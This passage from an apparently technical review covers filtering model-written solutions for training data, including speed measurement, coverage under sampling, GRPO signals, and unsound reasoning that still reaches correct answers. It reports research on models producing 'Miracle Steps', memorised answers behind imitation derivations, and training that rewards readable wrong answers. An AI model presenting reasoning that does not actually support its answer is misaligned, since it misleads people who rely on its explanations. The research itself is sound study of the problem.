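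A program's running time, unlike the length of a route, varies from one run to the next. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (Chambon, Zheng et al., 2026) deals with this problem at length. It compares generated programs with human solutions to the same programming-contest problem, ranked from fastest to slowest. At the 30th percentile, for example, a program counts only if it is correct and no slower than the human solution at that percentile. At the 100th percentile, only correctness matters.

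The original tests were too small to rank programs by running time. They took 0.088 seconds on average, so a delay of a few hundredths of a second could decide the result. The researchers added 352,740 tests with larger inputs. With these tests, the running times of human solutions differed enough to rank programs on 48.2% of problems, up from at most 3.8%.

Measured speed also depended on the machine. When the researchers timed programs on the same computers that were training the model, rerunning unchanged code moved its rank by an average of 41.2 percentile points. They also cite earlier work in which identical code appeared to run 1.91 times faster. A filter based on such timings would keep or discard many programs according to how busy the computer was. On separate, isolated machines, with percentiles averaged over the tests, the rank moved by only about 3 points.

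Chambon and colleagues used their measurements as rewards in reinforcement learning, but a filter would need equally reliable measurements. When a 32-billion-parameter model was trained on correctness alone, 30.7% of its programs were correct and at least as fast as the 50th percentile. The best speed-aware training raised this to 50.4% and left the share of correct programs about the same. Adding raw running time to the reward worked much less well. It produced a smaller gain in speed and 2% to 4% fewer correct programs.

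### Chess puzzles and ordinary positions

Exact match does little harm when a problem has only one best solution, and chess puzzles are chosen to have only one. *Generating Creative Chess Puzzles* (2025) describes how to check this with Stockfish, a very strong chess program. If Stockfish finds a forced checkmate within 15 moves, the solver must have no other way to force mate. The check repeats this test at each of the solver's turns.

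Razlighi and colleagues measured how well this works on puzzles from Lichess, a free chess site. Stockfish's top move matched the stored answer in 99.8% of 10,000 test positions, so exact match would have rejected it in only about 20.

In chess puzzles, most of the equally efficient alternatives to the reference solution are different checkmates. Lichess stores one solution per puzzle but makes an exception for mates in one: "Any move that checkmates should win the puzzle." *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines a stricter reward of 1 if every move matches the stored line and 0 otherwise. Under this reward as written, a model that finds a different checkmate on the last move gets 0, even though it wins the game.

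In *Generalization or Memorization?*, Tang (2026) scored chess models with a rule that in effect accepts any move that forces checkmate in as few moves as the reference. If the solver can force mate in three, any move that leaves a forced mate in two is correct, even if it differs from the stored move.

In ordinary chess positions, unlike in puzzles, several moves may be about equally good. Tang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Chess Reasoning in Language Models via Master Distillation*, give this as a reason to train on puzzles, where they could reward a model simply for matching Stockfish's move. Matching the reference also becomes less likely over a sequence of moves. With two equally good moves at each of three turns, a perfect player who chooses between them at random matches the reference line only one time in eight.

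The board game Go gives an idea of how large the problem can be. Razlighi and colleagues took positions from games between strong amateurs and used the move preferred by KataGo, a strong Go program, as the reference. The amateurs had played that move in only 39.5% of positions, and even KataGo's own neural network, without search, chose it in only 74.0%. Some of the other moves were surely worse, but it's hard to believe all of them were. Connect Four is much simpler and a computer can solve it exactly, so for that game the researchers could accept any move that was as good as the best one.

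When near-equal solutions are common, developers can give partial credit. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu, 2026) scored each chess move by its rank among the legal moves, from 1 for the best to 0 for the worst, and filtered model-written solutions for training by keeping those that scored above a threshold. But rank is a crude measure of quality. With 30 legal moves, the second-best move scores 0.97 even if it loses the game and the best move wins.

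For routes and plans, a ratio of lengths is more informative. Lehnert and colleagues evaluated their models by dividing the optimal length by the length of the plan. A 12-move plan for a puzzle that can be solved in 10 moves scores 0.83, and a plan that fails scores 0. A developer who wants to allow small inefficiencies could, for example, keep every plan that scores above 0.9.

### What an efficiency requirement can cost

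The reference may not be efficient. If it is a 12-move route where 10 moves suffice, the rule c(y) ≤ c(R) will accept routes of 10, 11 and 12 moves, so the student will learn from some mildly wasteful routes. Exact match does worse, since it rejects the 10-move routes and keeps only the 12-move reference. The obvious remedy is to replace the reference with the most efficient valid solution found so far, though that may still not be optimal.

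Checking that a route reaches the exit is easy, but showing that no shorter route exists may take a long search. Even on a 7-by-7 Sokoban grid with two boxes, some of A-star's recorded searches were almost 100,000 tokens long. Lehnert and colleagues dropped every search over 10,000 tokens because longer sequences did not fit in memory, so the puzzles that needed the most searching never reached the training set. They also warn that the length of a search may grow exponentially with the length of the optimal plan. A developer who requires proof of optimality will therefore tend to train on easier problems. Comparing solutions with a good human one, as Chambon and colleagues did, avoids this problem.

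The most serious objection to requiring efficiency is that it can leave no solutions to problems for which correct ones are already rare. Suppose that one correct solution in five is efficient enough to keep, on easy and hard problems alike, and the generator attempts each problem 32 times. At a solve rate of 50%, the requirement lowers the chance of keeping at least one solution from almost 100% to 97%. At a solve rate of 2%, it lowers the chance from 48% to 12%. The drop is larger on the harder problem because 32 attempts produce less than one correct solution on average, compared with 16 on the easier one.

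The share of programs that pass can drop quickly as the speed requirement tightens. For the 32-billion-parameter model trained on correctness alone, tightening the requirement from the 50th to the 30th percentile cut the share that qualified from 30.7% to 13.7%. Most of the correct programs that met the looser standard were too slow for the stricter one.

Developers can avoid this loss by ranking correct solutions by efficiency instead of setting a fixed limit. Xie and colleagues always kept the best successful attempt at a question, however wasteful it was, and Lehnert and colleagues kept the original search when the model produced nothing better. Either way, every problem with a correct solution stays in the training set. The drawback is that if the generator's only correct solution is inefficient, the student learns that inefficient method. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that in very specialised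 fields their model may never find an efficient path, which would leave their reinforcement learning without an efficient target.

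## How many hard problems keep any solution at all

Even without an efficiency requirement, a hard problem can end up with no solutions in the training set. This casts doubt on the third premise, that enough solutions survive filtering on the problems that matter.

### The chance of keeping at least one solution

Write *p* for a problem's solve rate, which earlier formulas called *Z*, and suppose the match rule makes no mistakes. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p. Attempts at the same problem are independent random draws, so *k* attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. The chance of keeping at least one solution is therefore

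1 − (1 − p)ᵏ,

and the expected number of kept solutions is kp. For a 95% chance of keeping something, *k* has to be at least log 0.05 / log(1 − p). When *p* is small this is about 3/p, or three times the average number of attempts per kept solution.

| Solve rate | Expected number kept from 4 attempts | Chance of keeping at least one of 4 | Attempts needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 3 | 99.6% | 3 |
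| 50% | 2 | 94% | 5 |
| 10% | 0.4 | 34% | 29 |
| 1% | 0.04 | 4% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 0.004 | 0.4% | 2,995 |

Making the same number of attempts at every problem can tilt the training set heavily toward easy problems. Take 1,000 problems, half with a solve rate of 50% and half with a solve rate of 1%. Four attempts at each produce about 1,000 correct solutions to the easier half and 20 to the harder half, so the harder half supplies only 2% of the training set. With 100 attempts at each, the share of harder problems that keep at least one solution rises from 4% to 63%. But those problems still supply only 2% of the solutions, because the number of solutions to the easier half grows by the same factor. A cap of 10 solutions per problem, like the one Singh and colleagues used, would raise the harder half's share of the solutions to about 9%.

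The average solve rate of a problem set can hide all this. In the example, the average is 25.5%. If every problem had that solve rate, four attempts would cover 69% of them, but they cover only 49% because the extra attempts at easy problems are mostly wasted. Calculating the coverage of a whole set requires averaging the formula over its problems, as *More Bang for the Buck* (Meir, Keidar and colleagues, 2026) does. Suppose that near zero, the density of problems with solve rate *p* is proportional to p^(α−1), where a smaller α means more problems that are almost never solved. The share of problems without a solution then shrinks like k^(−α) as the number of attempts *k* grows. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) also proves the converse, so this slow decline appears only when enough problems have solve rates near zero.

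*When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) points out that under such a power law, halving the share of uncovered problems takes 2^(1/α) times as many attempts. That is four times as many at α = 0.5 and 16 times as many at α = 0.25. Meir and colleagues cite earlier measurements in which α was usually below 1. If the generator's solve rate on a problem is exactly zero, no number of attempts will help.

### Spending more attempts on harder problems

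Early training sets already leaned heavily toward easy problems. *DART-Math* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) examined part of MetaMathQA, a widely used set for which GPT-3.5 wrote new solutions to the problems in MATH. MATH contains competition problems that people have sorted into five levels of difficulty. Level 5, the hardest, has the most problems, but 51.1% of them received no new solution, and the level accounted for only 10.5% of all the new solutions.

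Tong and colleagues tried two remedies, using a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model to generate solutions. One was to sample until every problem had 40 correct solutions. The other was to make the number of correct solutions proportional to the problem's failure rate, with up to 192 for the hardest problems and at least one for each easy problem. Both methods stopped sampling a problem after a maximum number of attempts. The table shows the students' average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks, in percent.

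| Student | Equal attempts per problem | Equal kept solutions per problem | More kept solutions for harder problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 34.3 | 37.4 | 38.8 |
| Llama3-8B | 35.2 | 38.7 | 39.7 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 48.3 | 49.2 | 49.4 |
| Llama3-70B | 48.5 | 49.1 | 49.3 |

Each training set had about 590,000 solutions from the same generator, so the gains came from how the solutions were distributed across problems. These gains were mostly on harder tests. With more solutions for harder problems, Llama3-8B rose from 39.7% to 46.6% on MATH but slipped from 81.7% to 81.1% on GSM8K. The two stronger student models gained only about a point. Tong and colleagues suspect that these models had already learned most of what they could from the problems.

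This comparison holds the number of training examples fixed and doesn't account for the computing needed to sample them. Building the sets took about 150 million attempts and 160 days of computing on one A100 graphics processor. The table therefore doesn't show how much a developer with a fixed sampling budget would benefit.

A single solution per hard problem didn't help much either. When Tong and colleagues made sure that every problem in the ordinary training set had at least one generated solution, accuracy on MATH barely changed. On GSM8K, where the problems are easier, the same change raised accuracy by about 8 points when the training set was small. So each problem needs at least one solution, but the student seems to need several for hard problems.

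To maximize coverage on a fixed budget, a developer can try every unsolved problem once, set aside the ones that get solved, and repeat. Meir and colleagues prove that this does best on average when nobody knows in advance which problems are hard. Working on each problem until it is solved can use up the whole budget on one very hard problem. But their method solves the easy problems first and stops at one solution each, so it leaves the hard problems with one solution or none.

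Yao and colleagues set the number of attempts for each problem based on its acceptance rate and how strongly its solutions would change the model. Training converged two to four times faster than when every problem got the same number of attempts, and final accuracy improved.

*Dual-Phase LLM Reasoning* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, January 2026) uses a schedule that takes less compute. The generator makes two attempts at every problem, then 10 more at those it has not solved, then 100 more at those still unsolved. By the formula above, a problem with a 50% solve rate gets 4.5 attempts on average and keeps 2.3 solutions, while one with a 1% solve rate gets about 100 attempts and keeps one. The easier problem therefore keeps a little over twice as many solutions as the harder one, compared with 50 times as many under equal sampling.

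Liu and colleagues measured a small, mixed benefit when they added the resulting solutions to a training set of self-corrected answers. Accuracy rose from 75.4% to 76.0% on MATH-500 and fell from 16.7% to 13.3% on the 2024 AIME, a drop equal to one problem. They did not train a student on solutions from equal sampling, so the experiment can't show whether the schedule itself helped.

### How common methods can crowd out rare ones

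Extra attempts help only while the generator has some chance of finding a solution, and repeated training on its own kept solutions may reduce that chance. Bu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Biases in Post-Training*, give a theoretical account of how this could happen. They treat reasoning as a path through a layered network whose points are statements and whose links are reasoning steps. The model takes some steps often and others very rarely. A valid path counts as rare if it contains at least one rare step.

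One example in the paper is comparing numbers. To check that 3.9 is larger than 3.11, a model can compare the digits from left to right or do the arithmetic. To check that 0.8 + 3.1 is larger than 2.11 + 1.0, it has to do the arithmetic. If the model usually compares digits, most of its accepted solutions will too, and training on them makes the model less likely to do the arithmetic.

Bu and colleagues prove that, in their theoretical model, fine-tuning on accepted solutions eventually pushes the probability of every valid rare path arbitrarily close to zero. The fine-tuned model then fails on any problem that only a rare path can solve.

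A simplified calculation shows how filtering can make a rare method rarer. Suppose a generator uses a common method in 40% of its attempts and a rare one in 4%. The common method gives the right answer on 70% of problems and the rare one on 7%. The kept solutions that use the common method then make up 0.40 × 0.70 = 28% of all attempts, and those that use the rare one make up 0.04 × 0.07 = 0.28%. The ratio of common to rare was 10 to 1 before filtering and is 100 to 1 after it. If a student model copies that ratio and generates the next round of solutions with the same success rates, filtering them raises the ratio to 1,000 to 1.

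The result depends heavily on the assumption that a method's chance of being correct on a random problem is proportional to how often the model uses it. If both methods in the example were equally reliable, the kept solutions would have the original ratio of 10 to 1, and a student that copied them exactly would keep that ratio too. Common methods plausibly work on more problems, but there is no reason to expect strict proportionality. The proof also assumes that training follows the exact average update, with no penalty for moving away from the original model. Bu and colleagues warn against applying the result directly to large models.

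Real training sets are finite, though, which could make the loss worse. If a rare method accounts for one in eleven kept solutions, a set of four will miss it 68% of the time.

In a small simulation with four layers, fine-tuning on accepted solutions reduced the share of attempts that took a valid rare path from 8.07% to 2.33%, but raised the share that took the valid common path from 21.67% to 95.22%. The model became far better at the task overall, and the loss matters only for problems that need a rare path. Bu and colleagues also tested a version that stops training on paths the model already takes often enough. Valid rare paths rose to 17.42% of attempts, but 32.97% of attempts were invalid, compared with 2.45% under the ordinary method. Preserving rare methods can therefore substantially reduce accuracy on ordinary problems.

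### When every attempt fails in reinforcement learning

Problems that are too hard also contribute nothing in GRPO, the reinforcement-learning algorithm mentioned earlier. The model makes a group of attempts at a problem, and each attempt *i* receives a reward rᵢ of 1 if it matches the reference answer and 0 if it doesn't. The training signal is the difference between that reward and the group's average r̄:

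Aᵢ = rᵢ − r̄.

GRPO usually divides the difference between an attempt's reward and the group's average by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Before that division, if two of eight attempts succeed, each success has a signal of +0.75 and each failure has a signal of −0.25. If all eight fail, every reward equals the average and every signal is zero.

The signal is also zero if all eight attempts succeed, whereas a filter would keep all eight solutions. A group of *N* attempts has mixed results with probability 1 − pᴺ − (1 − p)ᴺ, where p is the solve rate. With eight attempts, this is 99% at a solve rate of 50% but only 8% at a solve rate of 1% or 99%. The variance of the reward, p(1 − p), is highest at 50%. The training method described in *DARE* (2026) therefore chooses problems near that solve rate most often, while still including some easy and hard ones.

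Lu, Kumar and colleagues (2026) measured how common the zero signal is in *MagicBeanStalk*. They had gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, make eight attempts at each of about 78,000 mathematics problems. About 88% of the problems gave no signal, mostly because they were too easy. The model failed every attempt at only 6.3% of them.

Some of those failures had more to do with the length limit or bad luck than with ability. On a harder subset, raising the limit from 16,000 to 64,000 tokens cut the share of problems with no correct attempt from 33.1% to 10.6%. When the same model retried about 1,250 problems on which all eight attempts had failed, it solved 9.5% of them at least once in eight new attempts.

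Developers can try to rescue such problems by showing the generator the reference answer or restarting from part of a failed trace. MagicBeanStalk, published in October 2026, instead uses a four-step method to turn the problems' solutions into new problems that the model can sometimes solve.

1. Stronger models solve the hard problem, and the method keeps a solution that matches the reference answer. If none of them succeeds, it drops the problem.
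2. A stronger model breaks the problem into at most three easier ones, then breaks those down in turn. The method keeps a breakdown only if seeing the easier problems and their solutions helps a weaker model solve the original.
3. A stronger model writes harder variants of the simplest problems and combines them, level by level, into a new problem with the same structure as the original.
4. The model being trained attempts the new problem eight times. The method keeps the problem if some attempts succeed and others fail, and at least one correct solution fits within the length limit.

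This method produced at least one usable new problem from 74.7% of the roughly 1,250 unsolved problems. Asking a stronger model to write variations did so for 43.8%.

Reinforcement learning on the new problems raised gpt-oss-120b's average on eight mathematics benchmarks from 61.2% to 69.8%. Training on the whole original collection raised it to 62.3%, and training on only the original problems with mixed results raised it to 67.0%. Selection alone therefore accounts for about two-thirds of the gain, although the training sets differed in size. In a separate comparison with the same starting problems and the same amount of training, the model scored 69.2% on four benchmarks after training on the new problems, 65.3% after training on the starting problems, and 63.9% after training on the simple variations.

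Those tests limited each answer to 16,000 tokens, as in training. When Lu and colleagues allowed 32,000 tokens, the model's lead over the untrained model on the eight benchmarks shrank to 1.5 points, so it may partly have learned to finish sooner. It was still 10.9 points ahead on 47 harder competition problems. The model also improved on the hard problems that supplied its training material, solving 25.0% of them at least once in eight attempts, up from 9.5% before training. The method can't help with problems that the stronger models also fail to solve.

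### Whether small models benefit from hard problems

Collecting solutions to hard problems is only worthwhile if the student can learn from them, and a small model may not be able to. In *Limits of Difficulty Scaling*, Yadav, Yadav and Goyal (April 2026) used GRPO to train models of 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters on four subjects from MATH. They trained each model once on all five difficulty levels and once on only Levels 1 to 3. The 1.5-billion-parameter model did better on the hard levels when trained without them, scoring 29.0% instead of 24.9% on Level 4 and 14.9% instead of 12.5% on Level 5.

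The smaller training set doesn't explain the improvement. When Yadav and colleagues trained the same model on a random sample of all five levels, equal in size to the easier set, it did worse than with the full set. They think small models solve the hard problems so rarely that those problems add mostly noise.

The evidence for this is weak. The scores are averages over the four subjects, and geometry accounts for about two-thirds of the Level 4 gain. In number theory, the two versions of the model tied. The 3-billion-parameter model scored almost the same overall with either training set, 46.9% and 47.0%.

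The training setup also made hard problems less useful than usual. The model had only four attempts at each problem and 768 tokens per attempt. A wrong answer to a Level 5 problem lost 2.3 points, while an attempt with no readable answer lost 6. Four failed attempts could therefore still produce a training signal, but it would reward the model for giving any readable answer, even a wrong one. A filter would discard all four attempts, which would waste compute but not teach the student that habit.

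Somewhat larger models have gained more from training on harder problems. Pikus, Tiwari and Ye (2025), in *Hard Examples Are All You Need*, sorted the GSM8K training problems by solve rate and trained models with GRPO on different tenths. Qwen3-4B gained 34.2 points from the hardest tenth and 3.5 from the easiest. Two 14-billion-parameter models gained 37 to 39 points from the hardest tenth and 8 to 15 from the easiest.

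But these are grade-school problems, and the model still solved many of the "hard" ones some of the time. For Qwen3-4B, groups had mixed results in 34.1% of training steps on the hardest tenth and 3.7% on the easiest. Llama-3.1-8B started out much weaker at GSM8K, so even its easiest tenth gave mixed results in 20.9% of steps. Its gains were much closer together, at 40.3 and 36.5 points. This fits Yadav and colleagues' findings if models learn most from problems they solve only some of the time.

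In all these GRPO experiments, the model learned from its own attempts. Filtering can instead use solutions from a stronger model, including ones the student would rarely find. Tong and colleagues trained Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B this way, and the models gained the most from extra solutions to hard problems. Yadav and colleagues did not test whether a 1.5-billion-parameter student would also gain from such solutions.

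## Correct answers reached by wrong reasoning

Extra attempts at hard problems are worthwhile only if they produce good solutions, but the filter compares only final answers. It accepted two muddled solutions to the German-class problem. The second premise is that such false acceptances are rare, but their frequency depends heavily on how hard the problem is.

### How difficulty changes what the filter keeps

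Call a trace sound if its steps are correct and lead to its answer. Let *s* be the share of a generator's traces on a problem that are sound, and assume that all of these reach the reference answer. Let *g* be the chance that an unsound trace reaches it anyway, through luck, cancelling errors or a remembered answer. The purity of the kept traces, meaning the sound share of them, follows from the earlier formula for a judge that accepts some wrong answers, with unsound reasoning in place of wrong answers:

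s / [s + (1 − s)g].

The table applies it with g = 0.05 and with g = 0.25, the success rate of random picking on a four-option question. "Gain" is the purity after filtering divided by the share of sound solutions before filtering.

| Sound share before filtering | Purity, g = 0.05 | Gain | Purity, g = 0.25 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 98.8% | 1.2 | 94.1% | 1.2 |
| 50% | 95.2% | 1.9 | 80.0% | 1.6 |
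| 20% | 83.3% | 4.2 | 50.0% | 2.5 |
| 2% | 29.0% | 14.5 | 7.5% | 3.8 |

Purity falls steeply as problems get harder, but filtering improves the pool proportionally more on the hardest problem than on the easiest. On the hardest problem, filtering raises the share of sound traces from 2% to 29%, a 14.5-fold improvement. The raw pool for the easiest problem is already good, and filtering raises its share of sound traces by about a fifth. So filtering can still help on hard problems even when most of the solutions it keeps are unsound.

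Filtering multiplies the odds that a trace is sound by 1/g, where g is the chance that an unsound trace reaches the correct answer. When g = 0.05, the odds rise 20-fold whatever the problem's difficulty. Odds of 4 to 1 on an easy problem become 80 to 1, while odds of 1 to 49 on a hard problem become only 20 to 49. About 71% of the hard problem's surviving traces are still unsound because the initial pool was much worse. Only training experiments can settle whether these traces harm a student.

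Unsound traces also distort the solve rate. A generator that properly solves a four-option question 2% of the time and otherwise guesses at random will answer it correctly 26.5% of the time, which moves the question out of Singh and colleagues' "very hard" band. Coverage can also mislead. If a generator cannot solve a problem at all but g = 0.05, the filter will keep about five unsound solutions from a hundred attempts.

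### How unsound traces reach the right answer

Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, collected correct-answer solutions from a 4-billion-parameter model that had learned by reinforcement learning on final answers alone. Four annotators sorted the flaws into six kinds, with these counts:

- Unchecked conditions (34), such as dividing by *x* without ruling out x = 0.
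- Numerical coincidence (22), such as cancelling the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4.
- Generalising from a few cases (21), such as testing n = 1, 2 and 3 and declaring a rule for every *n*.
- "Miracle Steps" (21), where the correct result appears after steps that do not lead to it.
- Convenient assumptions (18), such as treating a triangle as equilateral when the largest one happens to be.
- Errors that the question makes irrelevant (15), such as finding x = −5 instead of 5 when the question asks for |x|.

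*Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses four broader categories: jumps in reasoning, logical errors, calculation errors and conceptual errors. In its example of a jump, Llama-3.1-70B answered an AIME problem about overlapping subsets under seven headings, including one for deriving a formula and one for simplifying it. It never wrote down a formula, but it gave the correct answer, 245. In another example, a model misread how many 24s were stacked in a tower of powers and still found the right last digit, because every such tower ends in 6.

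Some of these flaws are worse than others in training material. A solution that doesn't rule out x = 0 is a slightly careless version of a good one, but a student trained on the seven headings learns to imitate the look of a derivation and then produce a number.

Mang and colleagues tested whether the model could produce answers like 245 without reasoning. They made it answer immediately and collected its 64 most probable answers to each problem. Across four benchmarks, this list contained the correct answer for 33% to 73% of problems, whereas a list of 64 random numbers would contain a given AIME answer only 6.4% of the time. The model's list contained the correct answer for 83% of problems with Miracle Steps, against 63% of problems with other flaws. The researchers suspect that the model memorised many answers during its original training, though they acknowledge that the evidence is only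 correlational. If they are right, asking for a number instead of a letter does not guarantee a small *g* when the problem and its answer are on the web.

Faulty reasoning is more likely to reach the correct answer when the problem comes with a short list of options. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) finds that a trace with a faulty step is much more likely to end in the correct answer on GPQA, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science, than on AIME. For example, a model can write down the wrong structure for a molecule and still pick the right option.

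### How often it happens

Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022) made the first measurements by difficulty in *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, which introduced Minerva, a Google model for mathematics and science. They read Minerva's solutions to 20 questions from each of the five difficulty levels of MATH. Among solutions with correct answers, the share with incomplete or incorrect reasoning was under 5% at Level 1, 10% at Level 2, under 5% at Level 3, 15% at Level 4 and 30% at Level 5. The share tends to rise with difficulty, though not smoothly, and with at most 20 solutions per level, the 30% is at most six solutions.

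They also looked at problems where only one of 256 attempts reached the right answer and a majority vote failed. They estimated that 30% of these lone successes used unsound reasoning, so most were real solutions. A lone success is weaker evidence than repeated successes, but a developer would be wrong to discard it as a fluke.

Wang, Yang and colleagues also found that false acceptances became more common as benchmarks got harder, from MATH up to olympiad-level problems. They had Qwen2.5-Math-72B write 256 solutions per problem, used a reward model to pick the best one, and checked that solution's reasoning by hand. The rate of false acceptances also depended on the type of generator. On AIME problems, a mathematics model with 1.5 billion parameters had a lower rate than the general-purpose Llama-3.1-70B, which skipped steps more often.

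Better generators reduce the problem but don't eliminate it. Xia, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Mathematical Reasoning Beyond Accuracy*, trained a model to score individual steps and applied it to 100 solutions per MATH problem from each of ten generators. The weakest generator, with 7.4% accuracy, had errors in 40.6% of its correct-answer solutions. As accuracy rose, this rate fell to around 20% and then stayed there. WizardMath-7B-V1.1 had 31.0% accuracy and WizardMath-70B had 18.7%, but their rates were almost identical, at 16.7% and 16.5%. With a fixed *g*, the formula predicts a rate of about 7% at 31% accuracy. So *g* seems to rise as models improve, with better models making less serious errors and more of their flawed solutions still reaching the correct answer.

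The worst figures for leading models come from Mang and colleagues, who tested them on 32 questions that the researchers' own small model had answered correctly at least once in 32 attempts, but never by sound reasoning. On these questions, they found unsound reasoning in 13.8% of GPT-5's correct answers, 29.6% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's, 42.3% of Claude Sonnet 4's and 48% of o4-mini's. These aren't general error rates, because the questions were chosen as likely to produce this mistake, and each percentage is based on fewer than 30 answers. They do show that the strongest models of 2025 still reached some correct answers by unsound reasoning.

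Newer measurements avoid that kind of selection. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, had GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each solve 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam. Physicists read most of the 237 traces, two language models debated all of them, and the lead author settled the disagreements. Of the 154 traces with a correct answer, 24 (15.6%) contained a false step, but the argument for the answer depended on the error in only two of them. The other errors were in side remarks, in lines of thought the model later dropped or repaired, or in numbers that could have differed somewhat without changing the result. One of the two serious cases asked which way a resonance frequency moves when a violinist puts a mute on the bridge. The model correctly answered that it falls, but argued from the amplitude, which is a different quantity.

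Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Jury*, used a panel of four language models to look for defects in 1,920 traces by Nemotron 3 Super, which had made 64 attempts at each of the 30 problems in the 2026 AIME. The panel found at least one defect that mattered in 505 of the 1,536 correct-answer traces, or 33%, and in 97% of the wrong-answer traces. Correct-answer traces averaged 0.17 defects that the panel classified as fatal, compared with 2.31 for wrong-answer traces. Nobody checked these verdicts by hand, so the 33% may include false alarms.

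Each of these studies also implies a value of *g*. If *p* is the solve rate and *f* the unsound share of correct-answer traces, then

g = pf / [1 − p(1 − f)].

The last column of the table applies this to the published figures, counting every wrong-answer trace as unsound.

| Traces | What counts as unsound | Solve rate | Unsound share of correct-answer traces | Implied *g* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
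| Minerva 62B on MATH (Lewkowycz and colleagues) | incomplete or incorrect reasoning, judged by people | 27.6% | 8% | 3% |
| LLaMA2-13B on MATH (Xia and colleagues) | a step with a low automatic score | 7.4% | 40.6% | 3% |
| WizardMath-7B-V1.1 on MATH (Xia and colleagues) | a step with a low automatic score | 31.0% | 16.7% | 7% |
| Three leading models on physics (Yeadon and colleagues) | any false step | 65% | 15.6% | 22% |
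| The same physics traces | an error that the answer depends on | 65% | 1.3% | 2% |
| Nemotron 3 Super on AIME 2026 (Wang, Singh and colleagues) | any defect that the panel thought mattered | 80% | 33% | 57% |

The two physics rows describe the same traces, but *g* differs between them by a factor of ten. Most of the disagreement about how well the filter removes bad reasoning is therefore about what counts as bad. If any false statement disqualifies a trace, the filter multiplies the odds of soundness by only about 4.5 on the physics questions and by less than 2 on the AIME. The physics figure rises to more than 40 when a trace is disqualified only for errors that the answer depends on. This looser standard seems closer to what a student needs in mathematics and physics, since a slip that the model later corrects may even be instructive. It is a poor standard for subjects in which every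 sentence is supposed to be true.

### Better answers and worse explanations in medicine

In *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning*, Jiang, Peng and colleagues (2026) had DeepSeek-V3.2 write solutions to 10,178 training questions from MedQA, a set of four-option questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. They kept the solutions that ended in the correct option and fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on them. Qwen3-8B improved by the usual measure, with test accuracy rising from 74.7% to 84.1% when it answered each question 64 times and the most common answer counted.

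The researchers then had another model, Kimi K2.6, check every step of one trace per question for factual errors. The share of faulty steps rose from 30.6% before fine-tuning to 50.3% after. DeepSeek's own traces on the same questions had a rate of 17.3%, so the student had not simply copied its teacher's mistakes. The absolute rates depend a good deal on the judge, but the share rose under every judge and prompt the researchers tried. Two clinical experts labelled 450 steps without knowing which model had written them, and both found an increase of about 13 points.

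Answers improved while explanations got worse because most of the improvement was on questions where the correct option had been the untrained model's second choice. A modest shift of votes among four options was enough to put it first, and this didn't require a better explanation of why it was right. The student also learned to write like a clinician without acquiring all of the knowledge behind such writing. Errors increased most in steps that propose or weigh a diagnosis, where the error rate rose from 31.1% to 61.8%.

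Nearly all of the training traces had passed an answer check, but the student still got worse at explaining. Filtering the student's own output by answer would not have caught the problem either, because the share of faulty steps rose from 22.1% to 37.5% on the 784 questions that the model answered correctly both before and after fine-tuning. Checking the option letter doesn't test most of the claims in a medical explanation. In one published example, both versions of the model correctly chose option D, but the fine-tuned version confused impaired diluting ability with impaired concentrating ability when it dismissed option C. The error didn't change the answer because the model was rejecting option C anyway.

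The experiment has no student trained on unfiltered traces for comparison, so we can't tell whether filtering itself made the explanations better or worse. About a quarter of the increase came from the 4.3% of training traces that the teacher wrote with the correct option in view. The share of faulty steps did not rise on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions with short explanations. For a weaker student, Mistral-7B, accuracy rose from 48.6% to 67.6% and the share of faulty steps fell from 56.5% to 49.1%, presumably because it had so much medicine to learn that the teacher's traces also helped with the facts.

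### Checking the steps as well as the answer

If a correct answer is weak evidence of sound reasoning, the natural fix is to check the reasoning too, but it is hard to do this accurately with reasonable effort.

Mang and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro write a marking rubric for each problem. The criteria targeted known kinds of flaw, for example by requiring a solution to verify that an operation is allowed. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model to score solutions against the rubric from 0 to 10, and used this score in reinforcement learning instead of the usual reward of 1 or 0.

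Coverage was also misleading on the 2024 AIME. After ordinary training on final answers, the model reached the correct answer at least once in 1,024 attempts on about 58% of problems, but it did so by sound reasoning on only 26.7%. More than half of the problems that an answer filter would have counted as covered had no sound solution. Training on rubric scores raised the share of problems with a sound solution to 62.6% and cut the number of Miracle Steps from 175 to 50. Errors that did not affect the answer rose from 67 to 118, which the researchers attribute to longer and more detailed solutions.

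A rubric takes one call to the expensive model per problem, whereas having that model judge every step of ten solutions would take about 200 calls. But the method needs a model that can already solve the problem. The researchers dropped every problem on which Gemini's answer disagreed with the reference, about 1,000 out of 10,000, and those must have included many of the hardest. Of the solutions that received full marks, 17.6% were still unsound.

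Some subjects allow reasoning to be checked without judgment. *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes one such check, called verifiable process supervision, and tests it mainly on chess. It works in three stages.

1. Fine-tuning on 10,000 synthetic traces teaches the model a fixed format. For each candidate move, the trace states what the move captures, how play might continue and how likely the player is to win.
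2. During reinforcement learning, simple text rules extract these claims, and a program compares them with the rules of chess and with Stockfish's analysis.
3. The model's reward combines the quality of its chosen move with a weighted average of the scores for its claims. The weights shift toward whichever kind of claim the model currently gets most wrong.

The table compares this with reinforcement learning on the chosen move alone. The fourth column gives the average gap between the win rates the model and Stockfish gave for a move. The last column gives the share of positions in which the model played the move it had rated highest in its analysis.

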